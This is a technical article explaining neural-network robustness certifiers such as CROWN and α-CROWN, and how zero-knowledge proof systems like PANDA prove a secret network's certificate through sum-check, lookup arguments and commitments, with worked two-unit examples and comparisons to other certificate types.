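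In deeper networks, the limits l and u of later layers depend on the slopes in earlier ones, so tuning the slopes also tightens those limits and brings the later lines closer to their ReLUs. Xu and colleagues found that α-CROWN could therefore produce tighter bounds than a linear program, a standard and much slower method, when the program used fixed hidden limits.

### What no choice of slopes can recover

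Even with the best slope, the bound on the example's margin is 0.217 instead of 0.3. The tightest convex shape around one unstable ReLU is a triangle, with the chord on top and the function below. At the input (0.6, −0.6), $h_1$ is 0 and $h_2$ is 1.2, but the triangle also allows $h_2$ to be 1.283. This excess of 0.083 equals the gap between 0.217 and 0.3.

This limit applies to every method that encloses activations one at a time. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds such methods could reach on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. These bounds were only slightly better than those of an existing fast method. The smallest change that made an attack succeed was consistently 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. The true safe radius lies between the two, because attacks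 can miss smaller changes that would succeed, but these methods may be unable to certify much of the robustness that some of these networks have.

Some methods get around this limit. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents tighter inequalities for single units, and a fast certifier based on them surpassed the best possible triangle bounds. The α,β-CROWN program, described in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), adds branch-and-bound, which splits the region when the bound is inconclusive and bounds each part separately.

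### Why these steps are easy to prove

A proof that a certifier accepted a network must cover every step that affects the result. CROWN's sequence of steps depends only on the public architecture, so two networks with the same layer sizes go through the same matrix products in the same order, whatever their weights.

Some decisions do depend on the secret weights, such as the sign of each coefficient. These are costly in cryptography. In SecureCROWN's two-party setting, a direct implementation would need a secure comparison for every unit, and Song and colleagues rewrote the conditions as arithmetic to avoid such branches. But there are few decisions compared with the multiplications: a product of two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications and leaves only n² signs to determine. The upper line needs no separate cases at all. As long as u is greater than l, its slope is

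$$\frac{\text{ReLU}(u) - \text{ReLU}(l)}{u - l},$$

which is 1 for a ReLU that is always active, 0 for one that is always inactive, and 11/12 in the example.

An exact search is much harder to fit into a proof. In a solver like Reluplex, the network's weights determine how many case splits the solver makes and where. A proof of such a run would have to cover all the cases, and its length could reveal something about the network.

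α-CROWN also searches, but the proof can leave that search out. A badly chosen slope makes the bound looser and never makes it false. The owner can therefore tune the slopes for hours and prove only the final pass, together with the fact that every slope lies between 0 and 1. Zhong and colleagues built PANDA on this division of labour: the prover looks for good lines outside the proof, and the proof shows only that the lines it found are valid.

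## Proving the bound computation without showing the weights

In PANDA, which Zhong and colleagues published in August 2026, the owner runs CROWN on the secret weights without any cryptography and records every intermediate value in a transcript. The owner then commits to the transcript and proves that its values satisfy CROWN's rules.

### What the transcript contains

For every layer, the transcript contains the coefficients A and constants d after each operation of the backward pass, the positive and negative parts of A, the limits l and u of every unit, and the slopes and intercepts of the lines. It covers the passes for both upper and lower bounds and includes the scaling factors and remainders that record the rounding.

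The two-unit network from the CROWN example has a short transcript. The prover bounds the rival's score minus the predicted class's score and has to show that this difference never exceeds 0. With a radius of 0.6, the last backward pass looks like this:

| Step | Committed values | What the prover proves | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from the last layer | $A = (-1, 1)$, $d = -1.5$ | $A = CW$, $d = Cb$ | sum-check |
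| Split by sign | $A_+ = (0, 1)$, $A_- = (-1, 0)$ | $A_+ = \max(A, 0)$, $A_- = \min(A, 0)$ | lookup |
| Draw the lines | $\tfrac{11}{12}z + \tfrac{11}{60}$ above, $z$ below | the lines enclose the ReLU on $[-0.2, 2.2]$ | activation check |
| Substitute the lines | $A = (-1, \tfrac{11}{12})$, $d = -\tfrac{79}{60}$ | CROWN's update rule | sum-check |
| Substitute the linear layer | $A = (-\tfrac{1}{12}, -\tfrac{23}{12})$, $d = -\tfrac{79}{60}$ | new $A$ = old $A$ times $W$, new $d$ = old $d$ plus $Ab$ | sum-check |
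| Compute the limit | $U = -0.2$ | CROWN's formula for the worst corner of the box | sum-check |
| Compare with the claim | – | $0 - U \ge 0$ | lookup |

In PANDA's largest test networks, most of these matrices have about a million entries instead of two, but the relations are the same.

To commit to so many numbers, the prover uses a scheme called Hyrax, which Wahby, Tzialla and colleagues (2018), in *Doubly-efficient zkSNARKs without trusted setup*, introduced as part of a general proof system. The prover arranges the numbers in a square matrix M and publishes one value per row:

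$$C_i = r_i H + M_{i,1}G_1 + M_{i,2}G_2 + \dots$$

Here $H$ and the $G_j$ are fixed public points on an elliptic curve, whose points anyone can add together, and $r_i$ is a random number that hides the row. A million numbers need about a thousand such commitments. The later proofs rely on the fact that adding the commitments to two rows gives a commitment to the sum of the rows. The checker can therefore compute a commitment to any weighted mix of the secret rows without knowing them. Hyrax needs no trusted setup and is secure under the discrete logarithm assumption with an idealized hash function. eid-privacy's *Hyrax* lists it as not secure against quantum computers.

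### Why a matrix product is cheap to check

PANDA's largest test networks require six large matrix products per certificate, three for upper limits and three for lower limits, with about a billion multiplications each.

Freivalds' method checks a matrix product D = AB with less work than computing it. The checker picks a random list of numbers x and compares Dx with A(Bx). If any entry of D is wrong, the two results differ for almost every x. For matrices of size 1,024, the comparison takes about 3 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion. But the checker must read all three matrices, and in PANDA these are secret.

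PANDA instead uses a protocol from Thaler's *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013) that requires only one number from each matrix. This number is the value of a polynomial at a random point, and it serves as a fingerprint of the matrix.

To form the polynomial, label the four entries of a short list 00, 01, 10 and 11. Exactly one polynomial in two variables x and y takes the right value at each label without squaring either variable. For the list (1, 2, 3, 4) it is

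$$a(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y,$$

and for (2, 0, 1, 3) it is

$$b(x, y) = 2 - x - 2y + 4xy.$$

Both polynomials also have values at points that are not labels. For example, they equal 14 and 51 at x = 5 and y = 3. Because the field is large, two different lists almost never have the same fingerprint at a random point.

### The sum-check protocol

Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives 2 + 0 + 3 + 12 = 17. If a prover claims this total, the sum-check protocol lets a checker confirm it with one fingerprint from each list.

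The prover first adds up the products over y = 0 and y = 1 only, leaving x open. This gives a polynomial in one variable,

$$g_1(x) = 4x^2 + 9x + 2,$$

which the prover sends. The checker confirms that $g_1(0) + g_1(1) = 2 + 15 = 17$ and picks a random value for x, say 5. The new claim is that the products at x = 5 add up to $g_1(5) = 147$.

The prover now sends the product of the two polynomials at x = 5 with y left open:

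$$g_2(y) = 18y^2 + 195y - 33.$$

The checker confirms that $g_2(0) + g_2(1) = -33 + 180 = 147$ and picks a random y, say 3. Since $g_2(3) = 714$, the checker still has to confirm that the two fingerprints at (5, 3) multiply to 714, which they do because 14 × 51 = 714.

A prover who claimed 18 would have to send a polynomial other than the true $g_1$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 17. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so unless the checker picks one of those points as x, the next claim is also false. The prover faces the same problem in each round and ends with a false claim about the fingerprints, which the checker detects. Lists of 1,024 entries take ten rounds, so the checker accepts a false claim with probability at most 20 divided by the size of the field, or about 10^−75 in PANDA.

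A matrix product consists of many such sums, since each entry of D combines one row of A with one column of B. Thaler's protocol reduces all of them to one. The checker picks two random points, $r_1$ in place of a row number and $r_2$ in place of a column number. With a tilde for the polynomial of a matrix, the following holds whenever D = AB:

$$\tilde D(r_1, r_2) = \sum_k \tilde A(r_1, k)\,\tilde B(k, r_2).$$

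The values $\tilde A(r_1, k)$ form a weighted sum of all the rows of A, and the values $\tilde B(k, r_2)$ form a weighted sum of all the columns of B. The right side therefore multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results, as in the example. If D contains any error, the equation fails for almost every choice of $r_1$ and $r_2$.

The prover can compute the matrix product by any method, outside the proof. Mixing the rows and columns takes on the order of n² more multiplications, compared with n³ for an ordinary product of two n × n matrices. In Thaler's test with 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, this extra work took 0.03 seconds and the product took 2.17 seconds.

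In Thaler's version, the checker has the input matrices and computes their fingerprints itself. PANDA's checker has only commitments, so the prover supplies each fingerprint with a proof, called an opening, that it matches the committed matrix. A fingerprint is computed by combining the matrix's rows using one list of coefficients, then taking the dot product of the combined row with a second list. The public random point determines both lists. The checker combines the row commitments using the first list to get a commitment to the combined row. The prover then only has to show that this row's dot product with the second list equals the stated fingerprint.

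Thaler's prover does not need to send the intermediate matrices in a plain chain of matrix products. CROWN, however, splits the coefficients by sign between products, so PANDA's prover commits to each intermediate matrix.

The commitments must come before the random points are chosen, because a prover who knew the points in advance could choose false matrices that have the right fingerprints there. Wahby and colleagues also remove the need for a live conversation. Their prover computes each random value by hashing everything sent so far, a standard technique known as the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. This produces a fixed proof that anyone can check later. PANDA's proofs are also publicly checkable, whereas SecureCROWN's two-party computation convinces only the parties who take part.

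### Signs and comparisons

Because a finite field has no built-in order, PANDA splits A by sign with a public table of pairs (x, max(0, x)). For each coefficient, the prover shows that the pair formed by the coefficient and its positive part is in the table. For the negative part, the prover negates both the coefficient and its negative part, then shows that the resulting pair is also in the table. In the two-unit example, the prover checks the coefficient −1 with the pairs (−1, 0) and (1, 1).

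Comparisons work similarly. To show that a number is not negative, the prover shows that it is in a table of the whole numbers from 0 to the largest value that can occur. For example, −1 appears in the field as p − 1, which is not in the table.

A proof that secret values all appear in a public table is a lookup argument. Papini and Haböck (2023), in *Improving logarithmic derivative lookups using GKR*, describe the one that PANDA uses. Take a table with the entries 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the secret values 2, 0 and 2. The prover commits to how often each table entry occurs, here 1, 0, 2 and 0 times, and then proves the identity

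$$\frac{1}{X-2} + \frac{1}{X-0} + \frac{1}{X-2} = \frac{1}{X-0} + \frac{2}{X-2}.$$

The left side has one fraction for each secret value, and the right side has one for each table entry that occurs, multiplied by its count. If one of the secret values were −1, the left side would contain 1/(X + 1), and no choice of counts could produce that fraction on the right. As with the matrices, testing the identity at one random X is enough.

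The method requires fewer than p lookups. A value that occurred exactly p times would contribute p/(X − w), which is 0 in the field, so the identity could hold even if that value was not in the table. PANDA's field is far too large for this to happen.

Millions of lookups produce millions of fractions. The prover adds them in pairs, using

$$\frac{a}{b} + \frac{c}{d} = \frac{ad + bc}{bd},$$

then adds the results in pairs, and continues until one fraction is left. A sum-check proof covers each level of this tree. In an earlier version of the method, the prover had to commit to additional values for the fractions themselves. Now the counts are the only extra commitment, and Papini and Haböck estimated that this makes the prover's work at least ten times cheaper with commitments based on elliptic curves. Even so, lookups take up most of the prover's time in the PANDA networks for which Zhong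 and colleagues give a breakdown.

The prover must also prove that it rounded correctly, since it could otherwise round in whichever direction helps. For each division, it commits to the remainder and uses a lookup to show that the remainder is in the allowed range.

### Linking the steps together

Even if every step is proved correctly, the conclusion can be false when a step doesn't use the numbers proved in the previous one. For example, the two-unit network is not robust at a radius of 0.9, because at the input (0.9, −0.9), $h_1$ is 0 and $h_2$ is 1.8, so the margin is −0.3. A dishonest prover could first prove, correctly, that both units' totals lie between −0.8 and 2.8, then draw the lines for the second unit over the interval from −2 to −1. The ReLU is 0 there, so both lines are 0 and $h_2$ drops out of the bound. With a slope of 0 for the lower line under $h_1$, the calculation gives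 a margin of at least 1.5.

PANDA prevents this by requiring either that all uses of a value share one commitment or that the prover prove that two committed values are equal. The prover must draw the lines over the same limits that the earlier step produced, and the backward pass must use the same lines that passed the activation check. Every product with a weight matrix must use the weights from the owner's original commitment.

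To complete the proof of the public claim, the prover shows by lookup that no entry of $u - U$ is negative, where $U$ is the list of upper bounds from the final layer. In the example, the difference is 0.2, but the checker learns only that it is at least 0.

### Enclosing a ReLU

CROWN's bounds are valid only if each pair of lines encloses the activation function over the unit's whole interval. A lookup can confirm that a line is above the function at one point, but an interval contains infinitely many points, and the function could cross the line at a point between two that were tested.

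For a ReLU, the shape of the function solves the problem. Its graph only bends upwards, so a line that meets it at both ends of an interval can't pass below it in between. The prover therefore proves two equations for the upper line $h_U$:

$$h_U(l) = \text{ReLU}(l), \qquad h_U(u) = \text{ReLU}(u).$$

In the example, the upper line $\tfrac{11}{12}z + \tfrac{11}{60}$ gives −11/60 + 11/60 = 0 at −0.2, which is the ReLU's value there. At 2.2 it gives 121/60 + 11/60 = 2.2, which also matches. CROWN had to divide to find the slope of 11/12, but the check uses only multiplication and addition.

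The lower line has the form $az$, and CROWN sets $a$ to 0 or 1. The prover shows that the intercept is 0 and that

$$a(a - 1) = 0.$$

In a field, a product is 0 only if one of its factors is 0, so this equation allows only 0 and 1. The lower lines in the example have a slope of 1 and pass. The slope of 11/12 that α-CROWN finds for the first unit would fail, although it is valid and gives a better bound. For α-CROWN, Zhong and colleagues replace the equation with a lookup that shows $a$ lies between 0 and 1.

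### Why curved functions need more checks

Sigmoid and tanh are S-shaped curves that bend upwards to the left of 0 and downwards to the right, so checking only the ends of the interval is no longer enough. For tanh on the interval from −1 to 2, the line through the two end points is about 0.10 at z = 0.5, but tanh is 0.46 there.

Zhong and colleagues reduce the problem to four points. Consider the gap between a proposed upper line and the curve,

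$$h(z) - \sigma(z),$$

where σ is the activation function. The line is valid if the gap is never negative on the interval. A smooth function reaches its lowest value on an interval either at an end or at a point where its slope is 0. The slope of the gap is 0 exactly where the curve is as steep as the line. On an S-shaped curve, there are only two such points, $z_1$ on the left of 0 and $z_2$ on the right, because the steepness rises steadily up to 0 and falls steadily afterwards. (If the line is as steep as the curve at 0, the two points coincide there.) Zhong and colleagues call them tangency points, although the line does not have to touch the curve at either of them. If the gap is not negative at the two ends or at any tangency point inside the interval, it is not negative anywhere on the interval.

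For tanh on the interval from −1 to 2, CROWN's upper line starts on the curve at the left end and touches it again further right. This line is about 0.816z + 0.055, with tangency points at about ±0.458. The four points give these values:

| Point | z | Line | tanh | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left end, $l$ | −1 | −0.762 | −0.762 | 0 |
| Left tangency point, $z_1$ | −0.458 | −0.319 | −0.429 | 0.109 |
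| Right tangency point, $z_2$ | 0.458 | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0 |
| Right end, $u$ | 2 | 1.687 | 0.964 | 0.723 |

No gap is negative, so the line is above tanh or touches it throughout the interval.

### Removing the cases

Both tangency points are inside the interval here, but for other units one or both lie outside it, where the gap does not matter. The obvious proof would therefore have the prover state, and prove, which of three cases holds for each tangency point: it is at or beyond the left end, it is at or beyond the right end, or the gap there is not negative.

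That statement would reveal something about $l$ and $u$, which depend on the secret weights. One answer reveals little, but a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units has 3,072 hidden units, each with two lines and two tangency points per line. A single certificate would therefore disclose 12,288 answers, and certificates for other inputs would disclose more.

Zhong and colleagues avoid the cases by using conditions that have the same form for every unit. For an upper line, the prover shows that the gap is not negative at $l$, $u$ and $z_1$, and that

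$$(u - z_2)\,\big(h(z_2) - \sigma(z_2)\big) \ge 0.$$

If $z_2$ is to the left of $u$, the first factor is positive, so the gap at $z_2$ cannot be negative. If $z_2$ equals $u$, the product is 0, and the check at the right end already covers that point. If $z_2$ is to the right of $u$, it is outside the interval, so the gap there doesn't affect whether the line is valid. The product condition still requires the line to be at or below the curve at $z_2$, but CROWN's lines always satisfy this.

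On the interval from −1 to 2, the product is (2 − 0.458) × 0 = 0, and the line passes. If the interval ends at 0.2 instead, CROWN uses the line through the two end points, about 0.799z + 0.038, and $z_2$ moves to about 0.482. The line is 0.025 below tanh there, so both factors are negative, their product is about 0.007, and this line also passes. The checker sees the same kind of proof in both cases and cannot tell which case it is checking.

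The conditions also reject some valid lines. If the second line were raised by 0.1, it would still lie above tanh on the whole interval from −1 to 0.2, though less tightly. But the gap at $z_2$ would become positive while $u - z_2$ remained negative, so the check would fail. Zhong and colleagues proved that every line the standard CROWN algorithm selects meets the conditions in exact arithmetic. A prover who used other lines, for example after tuning them as α-CROWN does for ReLUs, could have a valid line rejected.

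Lower lines need the mirror image of these conditions. The check at $z_2$ becomes unconditional, and the product condition moves to the left:

$$(z_1 - l)\,\big(\sigma(z_1) - h(z_1)\big) \ge 0.$$

The prover also has to show that $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the tangency points, because otherwise it could choose two points where the bound holds and hide a crossing elsewhere. PANDA uses one public table for the activation function and another for its slope. The prover looks up the function's slope at both points, proves that it equals the slope of the line, and shows that $z_1 \le 0 \le z_2$. Each upper line requires six table lookups, six comparisons and two equations, whereas a ReLU's upper line requires only two equations. Sigmoid and tanh have the same slope at $z$ and $-z$, so the prover can skip one slope check by proving that $z_1 = -z_2$.

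The table of steepness values can take up a lot of memory. Zhong and colleagues also describe a method that replaces it with the curve's average steepness over a short step on each side of a point. If the line's slope is between these two averages, a tangency point must lie within one step of that point. The method locates the tangency point only approximately, and it can fail near 0, where the steepness stops rising and starts to fall. The prover then has to use smaller steps or return to the table.

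### What the checker does

The checker starts with the public statement and the commitments to the transcript. From the architecture, it works out which proofs must be present and what each of them must show. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It compares the proofs it received with this list, and rejects the certificate if any proof is missing, duplicated, superfluous, malformed or in the wrong place.
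2. It runs the checking procedure for every arithmetic proof, every lookup proof and every proof about a pair of lines.
3. It accepts only if all of them pass.

The comparison with the list is as important as the cryptography. Without it, a prover whose network is not robust could run CROWN honestly, prove every step except the final comparison with $u$, and submit a file in which every proof passes.

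The checker must also take the public values from a source it trusts. It should use the radius and claim the parties agreed on and the weight commitment the owner published earlier, rather than values that arrive with the proof. The lookup tables must also come from a trusted source, because a prover who could supply a table of non-negative numbers that included p − 1 could pass off −1 as non-negative. The tables contain no secrets, so the checker can compute them itself.

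### The missing zero-knowledge layer

The protocol described so far would keep the weights secret if each of its parts did. But in the prototype that Zhong and colleagues released and measured, Hyrax, Thaler's protocol and the lookup argument are not zero-knowledge. They prevent the prover from cheating but do not hide the data.

One leak appears in the sum-check example, where the prover openly sends the polynomials $g_1$ and $g_2$ and the fingerprints 14 and 51, all computed from the two lists. Anyone who sees a fingerprint learns one equation about the secret entries.

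Openings can leak much more. *Hyrax polynomial commitment scheme* describes a plain variant of Hyrax in which the prover sends the mixed row itself. For a weight matrix with 1,024 rows and columns, this reveals 1,024 numbers, each a weighted sum of one column of weights, with known coefficients. About 1,024 such openings at different random points would give enough equations to solve for the whole matrix. In a four-layer network, the first weight matrix enters six products per certificate. If the prover opened the matrix separately for each product, about 170 certificates would reveal it. The plain variant also omits the random number $r_i$ from the commitments, so anyone who guesses a row of weights can check the guess.

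Wahby and colleagues explain how to close such leaks. The prover sends commitments to the coefficients of $g_1$ instead of the coefficients themselves. The checker has to test whether $g_1(0) + g_1(1)$ equals the claimed sum. This test involves only additions and multiplications by known numbers, so the checker can perform it on the commitments without seeing the coefficients. For openings, the prover keeps the mixed row secret and gives a zero-knowledge proof that this row leads to the right result.

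Zhong and colleagues estimate that zero-knowledge versions of all three parts would increase the prover's time by only a small constant factor. They base this on experience with other proof systems and have not measured it for PANDA. The estimate is plausible for the matrix products, because a sum-check over 1,024 terms needs only ten polynomials with three coefficients each, far fewer values than the million entries that the prover has already committed to. The increase also depends on the implementation. Wahby and colleagues found that a direct conversion of their own protocol required a lot of computation and communication, especially for the checker, and that a more careful design reduced both by a factor of three to five. Zhong and colleagues do not estimate the checker's time or the size of the proof.

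## Kinds of certificate other than linear bounds

Some certifiers produce evidence of robustness other than CROWN's linear bounds. The kind of evidence affects what the prover has to commit to, how much there is to check and which true claims can get a certificate. FairProof and Azkaban already use two of these other kinds. The zero-knowledge designs below for branch-and-bound trees, Lipschitz bounds, randomized smoothing and Lean proofs are hypothetical, although researchers have built some of the parts.

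At the input (1, 0), the two-unit network from the CROWN example is robust up to a radius of exactly 0.75, whether the region is a box or a ball. CROWN can certify boxes up to a radius of 0.667.

### FairProof's walk through linear regions

FairProof searches the regions in which a ReLU network is linear. Each region has flat faces and corresponds to one combination of active and inactive ReLUs. In the two-unit network, the lines $x_1 + x_2 = 0$ and $x_1 = x_2$ divide the plane into four regions. Both ReLUs are active around (1, 0), and the margin there is $2x_2 + 1.5$.

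Yadav and colleagues adapted GeoCert, an algorithm that Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis published in 2019. GeoCert starts in the region that contains the input, lists that region's faces by their distance from the input, and takes the nearest one. If another region lies behind that face, GeoCert enters it, adds its faces to the list and takes the nearest remaining face. If the two top scores tie on the face, the search has reached the decision boundary, and the distance to that face is the exact radius. In the example, GeoCert crosses two faces at a distance of 0.707 and then reaches the decision boundary at 0.75.

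Finding the exact distance to a face takes a quadratic optimizer, which would take a lot of computation to prove. FairProof instead measures the distance to the whole flat surface that contains the face. This takes only simple arithmetic, and the resulting radius is never too large, but it can be much too small. Where only the second ReLU is active, the margin is $1.5 - x_1 + x_2$. The line where this equals 0 is 0.354 from the input, but its nearest point lies in a different region, where the formula doesn't apply. A search that follows FairProof's rules would stop there and return 0.354 instead of 0.75.

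Before deployment, the owner computes a representative point for every region and every face. For each customer's input, the owner then proves five things:

- The first region contains the input and belongs to the committed network. The prover shows this by computing which ReLUs are active at the input.
- The distances to the faces are correct.
- Each new region differs from its neighbour in exactly one ReLU and shares the face that the search crossed.
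- The two scores tie at the representative point of the last face.
- Each face that the search took was the nearest one left on the list.

Without the last check, a prover could skip a nearby decision boundary and report a more distant one.

The proof for a customer covers only the regions that the search visited, but the preparation covers every region, and a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2^n. The networks that Yadav and colleagues tested had at most ten hidden units, and so at most 1,024 regions. A network with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 20 units has all of the roughly one million possible regions unless its weights have a special structure. Zhong and colleagues could not get FairProof to finish a single proof for an MNIST network of this size.

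Better engineering would not remove the exponential growth. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese et al., 2026) shows that, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of 3-SAT, plain enumeration is essentially the best possible method for several exact problems about ReLU networks. For larger models, Yadav and colleagues suggest certifying only the final layers. Such a certificate would cover changes to the hidden values that enter those layers, but the checker would still not know how far a change to the applicant's data can move those values.

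### Azkaban's zonotopes

*Azkaban* (Das, Ng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the enumeration. According to Zhong and colleagues, it proves the run of a certifier called DeepZono, which works with zonotopes. A zonotope expresses every number in the network as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each of which lies between −1 and 1. At a radius of 0.6, the inputs of the two-unit network are $1 + 0.6e_1$ and $0.6e_2$, so

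$$z_1 = 1 + 0.6e_1 + 0.6e_2, \qquad z_2 = 1 + 0.6e_1 - 0.6e_2.$$

Shared unknowns can cancel, as the inputs do in CROWN. For an unstable ReLU with limits l and u, DeepZono draws two parallel lines around the function and adds a new unknown for the position between them:

$$h = \lambda z + \mu + \mu e_{\text{new}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{u}{u - l}, \qquad \mu = \frac{-ul}{2(u - l)}.$$

In the example, λ is 11/12 and μ is 11/120. The $e_1$ terms cancel in the margin, which leaves

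$$y = 1.5 + 1.1e_2 + \tfrac{11}{120}(e_3 - e_4) \ge \tfrac{13}{60}.$$

This is the same 0.217 that α-CROWN reaches after tuning its slopes.

A prover for this method commits to the centre and coefficients of every unit. It has to prove one matrix product per layer, the absolute values that turn coefficients into limits, and the formulas for λ and μ. A proof that added unknowns only for unstable ReLUs would reveal how many there are, which depends on the secret weights. A prover can avoid this by adding an unknown for every ReLU and setting that unknown's coefficient to 0 where the ReLU is stable.

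The certifier's work grows as O(m²n³), as in CROWN, because the coefficient matrices get wider with every layer. For PANDA's largest network, it takes about 2.7 billion multiplications, half of CROWN's total, since one set of coefficients gives both the upper and lower limits. Even so, Zhong and colleagues report that PANDA proves faster than Azkaban and produces much smaller proofs. The design of the proof system probably affects these results more than the certifier's workload does. Azkaban's main advantage is a guarantee about rounding that PANDA lacks.

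### Branch-and-bound trees

At a radius of 0.7, the best lower bound that α-CROWN can find for the margin is −0.043, so it cannot certify the two-unit network. Branch-and-bound can, by treating the two states of a ReLU as separate cases. If the second ReLU is inactive, $h_2$ is 0 and the margin is at least 1.5. If it is active, $h_2$ equals $z_2$, and because $h_1$ is never below $z_1$,

$$y \ge z_1 - z_2 + 1.5 = 2x_2 + 1.5 \ge 0.1.$$

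Every input falls under one of the two cases, so the network is robust. This one split works up to 0.75. A certifier that split the first ReLU instead would still get −0.043 when that ReLU is active, so it would also have to split the second ReLU.

The splits form a tree, and each leaf is a case that the certifier has closed. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) extended Marabou, a solver descended from Reluplex, to record a short proof at each leaf. The proofs rely on Farkas' lemma: if a set of linear conditions has no solution, some weighted sum of the conditions is a contradiction. In the active case above, the multipliers 1 and 2 serve as the proof, because adding $h_1 \ge z_1$ to twice $x_2 \ge -0.7$ gives a margin of at least 0.1, which contradicts the assumption that the margin is negative. On the ACAS Xu networks, recording such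 proofs made Marabou 5.7% slower on average, and checking them was usually much faster than solving the problem.

Isac and colleagues wanted to catch bugs in the solver, and their checker could read the network. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) has the same purpose, but its proofs store less, recording only which ReLUs are active or inactive at each leaf. The checker calls Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, to confirm that no counterexample exists at each leaf. With the certifier NeuralSAT, this approach solved 363 of 400 problems within the time limit, compared with 70 for Marabou and its checker.

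The shorter format would be the wrong choice for a zero-knowledge proof, because the prover would have to prove a run of Gurobi at every leaf. With the right multipliers, the check at each leaf would be a weighted sum. The prover should therefore do the whole search beforehand and commit to everything it found, even though a checker working in the open can save storage by repeating part of the search.

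Nobody has published a zero-knowledge system for such trees. In one possible design, the prover runs CROWN once for the whole box and proves the limits of all hidden units, as in PANDA. These limits stay valid in every case, because each case covers only part of the box. For each leaf, the prover commits to the states of the split ReLUs and to the multipliers, and proves that the weighted sum is a contradiction. Each leaf then takes about as much computation as one backward pass with a single row, or 2.9 million multiplications on PANDA's largest network.

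Duong and colleagues found that α,β-CROWN's trees had an average of 230 leaves per problem. That many leaves would add only about 670 million multiplications to the 5.4 billion for CROWN itself. But some trees had more than 10,000 leaves, and the number of leaves grows exponentially in the worst case. Certifiers also tighten the limits of hidden units inside a branch. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* calls these steps bound tightening lemmas, and the prover would need separate evidence for each one it uses.

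The prover must also show that the leaves cover every case. Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues published a suitable tool, ZKUNSAT, in 2022. It proves in zero knowledge that a secret logical formula has no solution, by checking a chain of resolution steps. One such step combines "this ReLU cannot be active" and "this ReLU cannot be inactive" into a contradiction. The same kind of step can merge the leaves of a tree in pairs until only the root remains. ZKUNSAT cannot check the leaves themselves, because they depend on arithmetic with the weights.

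The length of a tree also leaks information because it varies by input, so an owner who publishes many certificates reveals where the network is hard to certify. ZKUNSAT likewise reveals the dimensions of its proofs. The owner could pad every tree to 256 leaves, but then easy claims would take as much work to prove as hard ones, and claims that need more than 256 leaves would get no certificate.

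Smaller trees would reduce both computation and padding. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose merging units with similar ranges. A two-part proof then shows that the smaller network satisfies the claim and that its outputs include every output the original can produce. They have not yet measured how much shorter these proofs are.

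### Lipschitz bounds

All the methods so far must be rerun for each new input, whereas a Lipschitz bound can be computed once and reused. It is a number $K$ such that the margins at any two inputs differ by at most $K$ times the distance between them. If the margin at $x_0$ is $y$, the network is robust within a distance $y/K$ of $x_0$.

ReLUs never increase the distance between two values, so the prover can take K to be the product of the layers' norms. A layer's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a change in its input. For boxes, the norm of a weight matrix is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. Both layers of the two-unit network have a norm of 2, so K is 4 and the radius is 1.5/4 = 0.375, the same as with interval bounds. For balls, the norm is the spectral norm, which is √2 for both layers, so K is 2 and the radius is 1.5/2 = 0.75, which happens to be exact.

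Larger networks rarely do so well. The product assumes that a change points in the worst direction at every layer, but these directions usually differ between layers. If the bound for each of four layers overstates the true effect by a factor of two, the certified radius is 16 times too small. Computing the smallest valid K instead is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, and approximating it is NP-hard for three-layer networks, as Froese et al. proved. An owner who wants useful Lipschitz certificates has to train the network to have small norms.

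A zero-knowledge version would need little more than the weights. To prove that a matrix W has a spectral norm of at most s, the prover can commit to another matrix R and show that

$$R^{\mathsf T}R = s^2 I - W^{\mathsf T}W,$$

where I is the identity matrix. Such an R exists exactly when W stretches no vector by more than a factor of s. Rounding would leave a small error in the equation, which the prover would also have to bound. For boxes, table lookups for the absolute values are enough.

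This part of the proof does not depend on any input, so the owner needs it only once per network. Each certificate after that requires proving one ordinary prediction and the inequality $y \ge K\varepsilon$, and K can stay secret. On PANDA's largest network, the certifier's work per input would fall from 5.4 billion multiplications to 2.9 million.

FairZK, a 2025 system by Zhang, Dong and colleagues, already includes a zero-knowledge protocol for the spectral-norm step. However, FairZK certifies fairness across a population, and no published system uses such a protocol for local robustness.

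### Why random tests are not certificates

*Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness* (Han, 2025), an honours thesis at Emory University, also avoids the computation that bounds require, by proving predictions at many random points of the box. Verifiable randomness prevents the prover from picking convenient inputs, and a zero-knowledge proof covers the network's computation on each input. On small synthetic networks, the method could distinguish fair models from unfair ones.

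The result is an honest test of a hidden network, but like any test, it does not certify robustness. If 10,000 random inputs all get the same class, the checker can be 99.9% confident that less than 0.07% of the box's volume gets a different one. But adversarial examples can occupy a share far too small to find by sampling.

A simple example shows how small the chance is that a random point in the box changes the class. Suppose the margin depends equally on all 784 pixels of an image, and the class changes once the margin has dropped by half of the largest drop possible in the box. An attacker succeeds by changing every pixel by ε/2 in the harmful direction. At a random point, most of the changes cancel, and the chance of a large enough drop is below 10^−42, so taking more samples would not help in practice.

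### Randomized smoothing

Sampling can support a real certificate if the owner changes the classifier. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and answers with the most common class. The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if one class wins with a probability of at least p > ½, the answer stays the same within a ball of radius

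$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A small shift of the input hardly moves the cloud of noisy copies, so the vote shares change slowly, however jagged the network is.

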